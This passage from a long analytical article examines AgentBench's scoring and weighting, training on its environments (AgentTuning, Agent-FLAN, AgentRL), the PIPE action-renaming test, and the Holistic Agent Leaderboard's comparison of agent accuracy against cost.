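contains no more than 3,500 tokens, and sends only those messages to the model. It also adds a notice of how many it has left out. The instructions always survive, and the oldest exchanges go first. Since every model divides text into tokens differently, the scaffold uses its own estimate, in which a word of n letters counts as n/6 tokens, rounded up.

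All models therefore lose history at the same point, including those that could have read much more. The limit may not have mattered often, since attempts that ended normally had a median of 6 turns and 1,850 tokens. But an agent that has searched a house for 25 turns may no longer have a record of the first cabinets it opened.

The software has three parts, which communicate over HTTP. One serves the model, another runs the tasks, and the third assigns attempts so that both stay busy. Tasks with complex environments run in Docker containers, and separate worker programs keep the environments from interfering with one another. Researchers can add a model just by making it available at a web address. A full test needs about 11,000 calls to the model, roughly as many as MMLU needs.

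### How eight scores become one

A plain average of the eight scores would give most influence to environments where scores are high, such as web shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average that 27 models achieved in that environment. The overall score of model m is

Overall(m) = (1/8) Σₑ sₑ(m) / āₑ

where sₑ(m) is the model's score in environment e and āₑ is the average of the 27. A model that matched the average everywhere would score 1. For GPT-4 the calculation is:

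| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Digital card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household tasks | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |
| Mean | | | 4.01 |

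One more point on the puzzles raises the overall score by 1/(8 × 3.5), or 0.036, compared with 1/(8 × 30.7), or 0.004, for one more point on web shopping. A point on the puzzles therefore counts about 8.8 times as much, even though there are only 50 puzzles and a language model judges them.

AgentBench's overall score can rank models differently from a plain average. Google's chat-bison-001 averages 20.5 over the eight environments and Anthropic's Claude Instant averages 19.7, but Claude Instant has the higher overall score, 1.60 to 1.39. Claude Instant scored 12.6 on the puzzles, and chat-bison scored 4.4. That difference accounts for 0.29 points of the overall score, more than Claude Instant's entire lead of 0.21.

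The puzzle average is so low partly because 11 of the 19 open models scored zero. A different set of models would have produced different weights. The next table shows the overall scores recalculated using the averages of only the eight commercial models.

| Model | Published score | Score if commercial models set the averages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 1.83 |
| Claude 2 | 2.49 | 1.07 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
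| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.32 | 1.14 |

GPT-4 stays well ahead, but the three models behind it reverse their order, even though no answer to any task has changed. The open models had done very badly at household tasks, so good results there counted for a lot, and both Claude models were much better at those tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Between the AgentBench paper's first preprint and its ICLR version, the overall score for the same version of GPT-4 fell from 4.41 to 4.01, even though its plain average rose from 43.7 to 49.1. The preprint had set the task weights using averages from a different group of 25 models. Some tasks and the card game's scoring also changed, so the weights explain only part of the difference.

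The averages have stayed fixed since the October revision, so adding a model can't reorder the others, as it can with HELM's mean win rate. GPT-4's score stayed at 4.01 when Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4 were added. However, every later model is measured against the models of 2023. The weights also stop balancing the environments as models improve. An agent that scored 100 in all eight would have an overall score of about 10.1, with 35% of it coming from the puzzles and 4% from web shopping.

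### The models of 2023

Among the 27 models used to set the weights, the eight commercial ones had an average overall score of 2.15 and the 19 open ones averaged 0.51. The commercial average is 2.32 in a chart in the ICLR version because the chart includes Claude 3 Opus (3.11) and GLM-4 (2.89). All the commercial models scored above 1, while the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96.

GPT-4 had the highest score in six of the eight environments. Claude 3 Opus led on databases with 51.7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo led on web shopping with 64.1. Liu and colleagues took GPT-4's 78% on household tasks as a sign of "practical usability", but they also wrote that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent. The second judgement fits GPT-4's other scores better, and even on household tasks it failed about one time in five, which is too often for a household robot to be very useful.

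Openness doesn't fully explain the large gap between commercial and open models. The researchers lacked the computing power to test open models with more than 70 billion parameters, and most of those they tested had 13 billion or fewer. The commercial companies did not publish the sizes of their models. But size alone didn't guarantee a good result. Llama 2 scored 0.78 with 70 billion parameters and 0.77 with 13 billion. The researchers repeated the runs, got the same result, and suggested that the larger model had too little training for its size or had not learned to follow instructions well enough.

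AgentBench also compares Llama 2 13B with Vicuna-13B, which started from the same base model but was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna scored higher overall, at 0.93, and the paper concludes that high-quality training conversations make better agents. The evidence is rather thin. On the puzzles, Vicuna scored 8.0 and Llama 2 scored zero, but in the card game Llama 2 scored 26.4 and Vicuna 0.1. Llama 2 would be ahead without the puzzles, and Vicuna would lead by far more without the card game, so the comparison mostly reflects how AgentBench weights 50 puzzles against 20 games.

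### How attempts ended

Besides the scores, Liu and colleagues recorded how each attempt ended. "Invalid format" means the scaffold couldn't find an action in the model's reply. "Invalid action" means it found one the environment doesn't allow. An attempt reaches the task limit when it runs out of turns or the model keeps repeating itself. The context limit affected only two older OpenAI models, which could read no more than 2,048 tokens. The percentages are averages over all models.

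| Environment | Completed | Context limit | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Digital card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
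| Web shopping | 54.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

The researchers conclude that the models were weak at long-term reasoning, decision-making and following instructions. They say the main cause of failure was reaching the task limit, which they attribute to poor reasoning and decisions. They attribute most invalid formats and actions to poor instruction following, which was a bigger problem for the open models. Together, these errors ended 24.0% of the open models' attempts and 10.6% of the commercial models'.

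However, "completed" only means that the attempt ended normally, and the table counts right and wrong answers together. In the operating-system environment, 75.0% of attempts ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%. So roughly 64% of attempts ended normally with a wrong answer, far more than the 23.9% that reached the limit. In the household tasks, almost every completed attempt was a success, because the simulation ends when the agent reaches the goal. On the puzzles, an agent that reaches the limit still gets credit for the key points it has found.

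The 53.3% rate of invalid formats in the database environment is largely due to its rules, which end an attempt as soon as a reply fits none of the prescribed patterns. In one case, GPT-4 had to change a sports team's capacity in a table. It explained how an SQL update works, showed a generic template and announced that it would run the operation, but it omitted the required "Action: Operation" label and never wrote the actual statement. The researchers suspect that models pick up such habits in training and fall back on them despite the prompt. In the first preprint, Liu and colleagues also describe models that sent several actions at once or apologised that a language model can't control an operating system.

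Other environments tolerate more errors. The card game gives the agent five chances to produce a legal move, and in the household environment the scaffold replaces a malformed reply with the most similar action on the list. The same habit can therefore end one task and do no harm in another, and the database score measures how well a model follows a format as well as its skill with databases. Strict formats have some practical value, as with HELM Lite, but many scaffolds would report the error and let the model try again, and several models were able to use such feedback. Claude 2, for instance, left out the quotation marks that MySQL requires around names with spaces. It corrected the column name after one error message and the table name after a second, then got the answer.

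For attempts that reached the task limit, the main symptom was repetition. These attempts lasted 25.5 turns on average. In more than 90% of them, at least two of the last ten replies were nearly the same, with a ROUGE-L overlap score of at least 0.8 out of 1. (The researchers counted only turns before the scaffold began to cut the history, so lost messages don't explain the repetition.)

In the soap task, for example, GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two basins and the toilet without success and reported that the task had failed. The environment returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 then tried the countertop, found the soap there, washed it and put it back. GPT-3.5 Turbo opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. The model output an apology, opened cabinet 1 again and repeated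 the same steps until the attempt ended.

Liu and colleagues explain this as a model losing track of its plan, but the scaffold probably contributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was at cabinet 1 and had not gone to cabinet 2, so "examine cabinet 2" was presumably not on its list of actions. The most similar action on the list would have been "examine cabinet 1", which would explain the odd reply. A better agent would have noticed after a few rounds and tried "go to cabinet 2", as GPT-4 did. A plain error message might also have broken the loop, but classifying the episode as "task limit" attributes it entirely to weak reasoning.

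### What changed between the preprints and the ICLR version

| | August 2023 | October 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Test tasks | 1,141 | 1,091 | 1,014 |
| Test set | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Effect of training on code | Helps some abilities, with trade-offs | Can improve agents | Helps on some tasks, harms on others |

The October and ICLR versions use the same eight averages for weighting. They differ by 77 tasks, all in web browsing, which went from 177 tasks to 100. Publishing the test set made the benchmark easier for others to run, but also made the answers more likely to end up in training data.

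The main change in the conclusions is about training on code. In the abstract of the October preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that it could improve agents' performance, but in the ICLR abstract they called its effects "ambivalent". Their evidence is a comparison of Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version trained further on code. On web shopping, CodeLlama scored 43.8 against Llama 2's 25.3 at 13 billion parameters, and 25.2 against 11.6 at 7 billion. In the card game, both CodeLlama models scored zero, while the Llama 2 models scored 26.4 and 6.9. They suggest that code training helps with fixed procedures, such as the shopping routine in the prompt's example, but may weaken more general thinking.

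The shopping result is fairly convincing, since it holds at both sizes over 200 tasks. The card-game result is harder to interpret. A model that plays legally and loses will normally do some damage, which earns points, so a score of zero suggests that CodeLlama hardly managed a legal move. That would be a failure to follow the format and reveal little about its strategy. The ICLR version also says CodeLlama did worse on the operating-system tasks. Of those 144 tasks, CodeLlama solved five at 13 billion parameters and seven at 7 billion, while Llama 2 solved six at both sizes. The revised claim is more cautious than the October one and probably closer to the truth, but these results can't establish much about code training in general.

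### An opponent and a host, but no team

AgentBench runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, so it compares models rather than complete agents. A high score shows that a model can act in these environments with little help, but a model with a low score may only need more help from its scaffold.

Two of the environments have a second participant. In the card game, the opponent is a simple program that follows fixed rules. In the puzzles, the host is a language model, but it is part of the environment and answers questions with no task of its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also tested as a player, with itself as host, and scored 10.5 on the puzzles. No environment requires several agents to divide up work, share information or agree on a plan, so the overall score doesn't measure how well a model would work in a team.

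AgentBench's public code also includes a game for several agents, but the game is not one of the eight environments and does not count toward the overall score. Liu and colleagues took it from another benchmark, AvalonBench, which is based on Avalon, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest.

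## Training on AgentBench's environments, 2023 to 2026

In AgentBench's original tests, models were given only a prompt, usually with one worked example. Two months after the benchmark first appeared, researchers began publishing models trained on the same environments. The same software can supply both test and training tasks, and training raised scores a great deal.

Training a model in AgentBench's environments is legitimate as long as the training tasks differ from the test tasks. ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping simulations that AgentBench borrowed, came with their own training sets. But training makes a high score harder to interpret, because the model may be good at working with unfamiliar software or may have learned how these particular programs work.

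### Imitating GPT-4

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, built a training set from six of AgentBench's eight environments, leaving out the card game and the puzzles. Four of the six already had training tasks. GPT-4 wrote new tasks for the operating system, with solutions and grading scripts. The researchers adapted database questions from BIRD, an existing collection, and automatically generated tasks that involved inserting, updating and deleting data.

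GPT-4 then attempted most of the tasks. The researchers kept only attempts with a perfect score, except in web browsing, where they accepted two-thirds. They obtained 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 tasks and named the set AgentInstruct. They trained Llama 2 to give the same replies, mixing one part trajectories with four parts ordinary chatbot conversations, and called the resulting models AgentLM.

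The next table uses AgentBench's weighting method with new averages, so a score of 1 is the average of the models in this comparison. The six other environments include web browsing, science experiments and AgentBench's card game.

| Model | Six training environments | Six other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| AgentLM-7B | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| AgentLM-70B | 2.55 | 1.40 |
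| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 2.75 | 2.13 |

AgentLM-7B beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on the types of tasks it was trained on, but scores less than half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on other types. Its lead on the trained types depends on the household tasks, where AgentLM-7B succeeded 84% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 14%. Without them, AgentLM-7B would score about 1.52 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 1.76.

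The smaller models' gains in the other environments don't seem to come from the agent trajectories. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations alone, it scored 0.64 in those environments, almost the same as AgentLM-7B, which trained on both conversations and trajectories. At 13 billion parameters, the model scored 0.81 with conversations alone and 0.78 with both. Only the 70-billion-parameter model clearly benefited from the trajectories, scoring 1.40 with them and 0.98 without. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on trajectories scored 0.09, well below the Llama 2 model it started from.

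Zeng and colleagues also checked whether test tasks had leaked into the training set. They looked for runs of ten tokens shared by both, allowing up to four mismatches, and flagged a test task if such runs covered more than 80% of it. They flagged seven of 1,021. In one, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and in a training task it had to heat the mug instead. This is fairly good evidence that AgentLM had not memorised the test. But the check covered only the tasks, not the commands and reply format, which were the same in training and testing.

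Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, found signs that models learn the format much faster than the reasoning. When they trained a model on recorded tool use, its error on the fixed structure, such as the labels "Thought" and "Action", soon dropped to 0.04, while its error on the content stayed at 0.54. They therefore rewrote AgentInstruct and a larger set of tool-use examples as ordinary conversation, keeping only 10% in the old format. They also added examples in which the model had no tools or didn't need any, because models trained on trajectories tended to call tools anyway.

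The new format helped modestly. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Agent-FLAN, averaged 41.7 on five benchmarks outside its training set, compared with 38.2 for a model of the same size that Chen and colleagues trained by the AgentTuning method on the same amount of data. In the training environments, Agent-FLAN scored 2.01 and the other model scored 1.89.

### AgentBench FC and AgentRL

AgentLM and Agent-FLAN learned by imitation. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The training framework came out in October 2025 with AgentBench FC, a version of the benchmark for both training and testing.

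AgentBench FC keeps five environments: household tasks, database, knowledge graph, operating system and web shopping. Each runs in containers, so thousands of attempts can run at once. The agent acts through function calls instead of free text. The overall score is the plain average of the five success rates, without the weights used in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also set the temperature to 0.8 instead of zero and averaged four runs, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

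In training, the model makes eight attempts at each practice task. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a penalty of 0.2 for running past the limit on turns or length. The basic algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt's reward R with the others in its group:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and the other six end normally but fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an A of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. AgentRL then rescales these values within each of the five environments so that no single environment dominates the training. In a separate experiment, removing this rescaling lowered the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 65.0 to 59.4.

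The same environments supply both the training rewards and the test scores. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to several open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and compared them with leading models of 2025.

| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 69.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
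| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, before AgentRL | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after AgentRL | 92.4 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 52.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after AgentRL | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |

A model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, has a higher average than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking. Its lead over Claude comes from the household tasks, where it is 23 points ahead, and from shopping, where it is 14 points ahead. It trails Claude by eight to eleven points in the other three environments. On the operating-system tasks, which probably resemble ordinary work the most, even the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than DeepSeek-R1.

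According to the appendix to *AgentRL*, Zhang and colleagues used the official training sets for household tasks and shopping. The tasks in those sets closely resemble the test tasks. For the other three environments, two commercial models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, generated and filtered new tasks, and the database set also includes BIRD's training questions. The appendix doesn't describe a search for near-duplicates like the one in *AgentTuning*. Nothing in it suggests that test tasks got into the training set, but readers largely have to trust that the generated tasks are separate from the test tasks.

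The 3-billion-parameter model's two large leads are in the environments with official training sets. This may be partly because its training data was closer to the test tasks there, but these environments also have the most distinctive rules, so learning the rules gives a model more of an advantage.

The table therefore compares quite different achievements. Its AgentRL rows show how well a training method can fit a model to five known environments. This is useful because a company with one repetitive job might prefer a cheap model trained for it. The rows for GPT-5 and Claude show how well a general model performs when working from a prompt, which is what AgentBench was originally designed to test. Their developers may also have trained them on public environments like these, but outsiders can't easily check.

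### What carried over to other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained five copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each in a single environment, and tested every copy in all five. The untrained model's scores, taken from their main results, provide a baseline for judging whether each copy improved.

| Trained on | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
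| None | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Household | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Database | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Operating system | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Shopping | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 |

The copy trained only on shopping scores 60.3 on shopping tasks and 0.0 on household tasks, but the untrained model scored only 8.7 on household tasks. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that such specialists fail to generalise, because the same copy also gained 14 points on operating-system tasks and nearly 10 on database tasks without training on either. Training on database tasks even produced a higher operating-system score than training on operating-system tasks.

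Much of this transfer may consist of basic habits, such as calling functions correctly and submitting an answer in time. The 14-billion-parameter model hit the task limit in 44.4% of its operating-system attempts before training and 11.8% after training in all five environments. Practice at finishing one kind of task could plausibly help the model finish another. It wouldn't teach the model the layout of a simulated kitchen or how to search Freebase, and scores on the household and knowledge-graph tasks fell whenever the model trained only on something else.

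The model trained in all five environments nearly matches the specialists, averaging 67.7 against 67.8 for the best specialist in each. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of "generalizable skills". The result shows that one model can learn five environments without much interference, but since the model trained in all five, the result doesn't show how it would do in a sixth.

For that, they used version 3 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. After AgentRL training, the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 59.9 to 61.4. Most of the gain was in multi-turn conversations, where its score rose from 16.2 to 19.2. Its score on one set of single-turn questions rose by 1.9 points, and its score on the other fell by 0.2.

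Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that their method can make function calling more general, and the multi-turn gain looks larger than the variation between runs. But the same model gained 33.2 points on AgentBench FC, about 22 times as much. BFCL also uses the same function-call format as the training environments, so it is a fairly easy test of transfer.

Agents that learn this way may also depend on having enough turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after such training on four other sets of tasks, including BFCL. The trained models' advantage shrank when fewer turns were allowed, and it reversed on some tasks. In two of the sets, where individual actions could also be scored, the trained model chose the better next action from the same starting point only 46.8% of the time in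 a coding task and 42.8% in a navigation game.

After a deliberate mistake, however, it chose better about two-thirds of the time. Training had apparently made the agent better at recovering from errors and keeping going, which uses up turns. If AgentRL's models improved in the same way, they could lose part of their lead where turns are tightly limited or actions can't be undone. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include AgentBench or AgentRL's models.

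### Renaming the actions

One way to find out whether a model understands an environment's actions, or has merely learned what to type, is to rename them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, published a test of this kind in February 2026 under the name PIPE. ("Trajectory-SFT" is training by imitation on recorded trajectories, as with AgentLM.)

PIPE puts a small program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the action names in the prompt and in later observations, but leaves the tasks and the descriptions of what each action does. In AgentBench's shop, `search` becomes `query` and `click` becomes `select`. In a harsher version, the names become meaningless symbols, `z1` and `z2`. When the agent uses a new name, the program translates it back, so the shop works exactly as before. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error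 message. Gu and colleagues run each agent with the original names (score s₀), the synonyms (s₁) and the symbols (s₂), and calculate

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

On WebShop the results were:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
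| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

For AgentLM-14b, presumably the 13-billion-parameter model that Zeng and colleagues released, Δ is −57.4. It appears to be better at the shopping task than any of the three commercial models when the original names are used, but changing two words leaves it barely able to do the task. Agent-FLAN's conversational training data did not prevent a drop here either.

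GPT-5 mini coped with the synonyms but did very badly with the symbols, so the symbols can make the task much harder even for a model outside the trained group. The synonyms are better evidence because all three commercial models handled them without much trouble and the trained models did not.

Results on AgentBench's other environments were more mixed. On the database, AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms, but the scores of the two smaller AgentLM models, which had the same training data, did not drop. On the knowledge graph, all three lost between five and nine points on average. Agent-FLAN's scores were stable on the operating system, the database and web browsing. They were also stable on household tasks and the knowledge graph, but they started at 0 and 2.5 there, so they had little or no room to fall.

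The household results are hard to interpret. AgentLM-70b lost 10 points on average, less than the 12.5 points GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each lost. Before any renaming, the three AgentLM models scored 5, 40 and 50, compared with 84, 76 and 86 in *AgentTuning*, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

In a second experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, Gu and colleagues trained four open models on recorded trajectories from AgentGym, another collection of environments, and tested them before and after. The results below, for Google's Gemma 3 12B in three of the environments, show how much the outcome can vary. The renamed scores are averages over synonyms and symbols.

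| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 22.5 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 22.3 |
| Science experiments | 38.7 → 84.7 | 32.7 → 53.8 |
| Web shopping | 16.0 → 86.5 | 13.2 → 77.4 |

With new names, the gain on household tasks disappears, but a little under half of the gain on science experiments and most of the gain on shopping remain. So training on trajectories can teach a model to shop without depending on the word "click", although AgentLM had not learned to do this.

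In one failed attempt, the action called `click` in training had been renamed `press`. The agent tried to click on a colour, was instructed to use `press`, and then tried to click on a size. When synonyms replaced the original names, Gemma 3 4B used an old name about 13 times per science task after training, compared with about once in seven tasks before it.

Trained models held up best in environments with few actions, such as a database that accepts only SQL statements and a crafting game with three commands. Gu and colleagues suggest that when there are fewer actions, models see more examples of each and learn what the actions mean instead of memorising their wording. This explanation fits the results in the science environment, which has more than 20 actions, but not AgentLM's collapse on WebShop, which has only two.

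They also tried offering both sets of names at once and counting which the agent used. Their measure of interface reliance over K tasks is

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[(oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1)] )

where oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of calls with the original names and the synonyms in task k. A value of 1 means no preference. The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. If an agent uses a synonym once in one task and the original names 20 times in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is 3.2. The researchers run every task twice, with each set of names listed first in turn.

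On household tasks, IR was 15.5 for the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM and 9.9 for the 70-billion one, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On WebShop, the two AgentLM models had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, although both had scored far worse there after renaming. Perhaps the models can use the new names as long as the old ones are also in the prompt. But IR is also 1 when an agent makes no valid calls, because each count then consists only of the added 1. The renaming test and IR evidently measure different things, and a low IR alone does not show that an agent will still work when its interface changes.

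Both tests could be useful during training. Gu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data and tested it after each. On the database task, the score with original names rose early while the score with new names fell, and the gap narrowed only later. Someone who watched only the score with original names might have stopped training when the model was most brittle.

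PIPE's trained models all learned by imitation, so these results don't show whether AgentRL's models have the same weakness. Reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a particular wording, but AgentRL also trains and tests with the same function names, so its models could still come to depend on them. Renaming the functions in AgentBench FC would be an easy way to check.

### The leaderboard in April 2026

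The website Steel.dev ranks AgentBench results, which now come mostly from the benchmark's function-calling version. On 16 April 2026, AgentRL's models held the first five places, with scores from 60.0 to 70.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the newest general-purpose model in the top ten. It came sixth with 58.9, followed by its Thinking version and three older Claude entries. Some scores came from the *AgentRL* paper and others from community submissions, and according to the site, not all of them have been independently verified.

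The top five models are marked in the notes beside their entries as having trained in AgentBench's environments, but they are ranked in the same column as the rest. A comparison of general-purpose agents should exclude them, though they may be the most interesting entries for someone who wants to train a small model for one fixed job.

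## Comparing whole agent systems: scaffolds, cost and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

AgentBench ranks models in one plain scaffold, but a company that deploys an agent also has to choose a scaffold and pay for every token. Two agents built on the same model can solve different tasks and differ widely in cost, and a table with one score per model leaves out both differences.

### Retrying instead of reflecting

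In 2024 most agent developers competed on accuracy alone. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-tested three prominent agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LDB debugs code that fails, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a comment on what went wrong before it tries again.

The researchers compared them with much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts vary more. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a larger one if that fails.

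Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. The papers that introduced the three agents had not compared them with methods like these, so it was unclear whether the gains came from debugging and reflection or just from several tries.

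Retrying suits HumanEval because the example tests can identify a good attempt, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks. They argue that if anyone can raise accuracy by calling the model more times, an accuracy figure reported without its cost can't show that one design is better than another.

They also showed that designers can reduce cost deliberately. On HotPotQA, where an agent has to find the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a question, they searched for prompts that were accurate and short. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at about the same accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

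### The Pareto frontier

Plotting accuracy against cost makes some choices easy. One agent dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are four invented agents, each with 100 tasks:

| Agent | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 40 |
| B | $20 | 44 |
| C | $30 | 60 |
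| D | $90 | 58 |

C dominates D, which costs three times as much and solves fewer tasks. No single agent dominates B, because A solves fewer tasks and C costs more. But a user who randomly sent half the tasks to A and half to C would expect to pay $20 and solve 50. Kapoor and colleagues allow such mixtures, so B is off their frontier too, leaving only A and C.

A and C are both on the frontier, so the choice between them depends on how much solving more tasks is worth. A costs $0.25 per solved task and C costs $0.50. Moving from A to C adds 20 solved tasks for an extra $20, or $1 each, so C is the better choice if another solved task is worth more than $1.

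### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In October 2025 the same group, based at Princeton University, published a leaderboard, known as HAL, that reports accuracy and cost together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, using nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. HAL's aim is similar to HELM's. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

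HAL's evaluation harness accepts any scaffold that can be started through a single Python function, `run`, which takes the task and returns the agent's responses. It runs each scaffold in a separate environment because scaffolds often need incompatible software. The harness records every model call, counts the tokens and converts them to a dollar cost. It can also spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

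The next table lists the benchmarks and the scaffolds that remained in the 2025 results. The task counts come from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of HAL's data.

| Benchmark | The agent's work | Tasks | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Multi-step web research | 33 | Browser-Use |
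| GAIA | Questions that need search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | CORE-Agent, generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing and plotting data | 102 | Self-Debug |
| SciCode | Writing scientific algorithms | 65 | Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing problems in real software | 50 | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | Episodic + Semantic |
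| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | Generalist |

Most of the scaffolds come from earlier research and each suit one benchmark. The HAL team wrote the generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues describe the design as three-dimensional, with models, scaffolds and benchmarks all varying, but only three of the nine benchmarks have two scaffolds. HAL therefore provides much broader evidence about models than about scaffolds.

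### What the extra money bought

The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on it for seven, and GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini were on it for four each. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier even with a low score, but the results show that more expensive runs often scored no higher than cheaper ones.

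Two entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard website scored 9.2% on SciCode, but at very different costs. Running o3 with a tool-calling scaffold cost $111.11, while running low-effort o4-mini with a scaffold that simply asks for the answer cost $1.74.

Prices complicate these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in dollars, but for three when they counted tokens, because its tokens were expensive. Prices also change, and o3's had fallen by 80% since its release. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, its costs exclude the discount that many companies give for text a model has recently processed. Agents resend their history at every turn, so most of their input can qualify, and real bills may be much lower.

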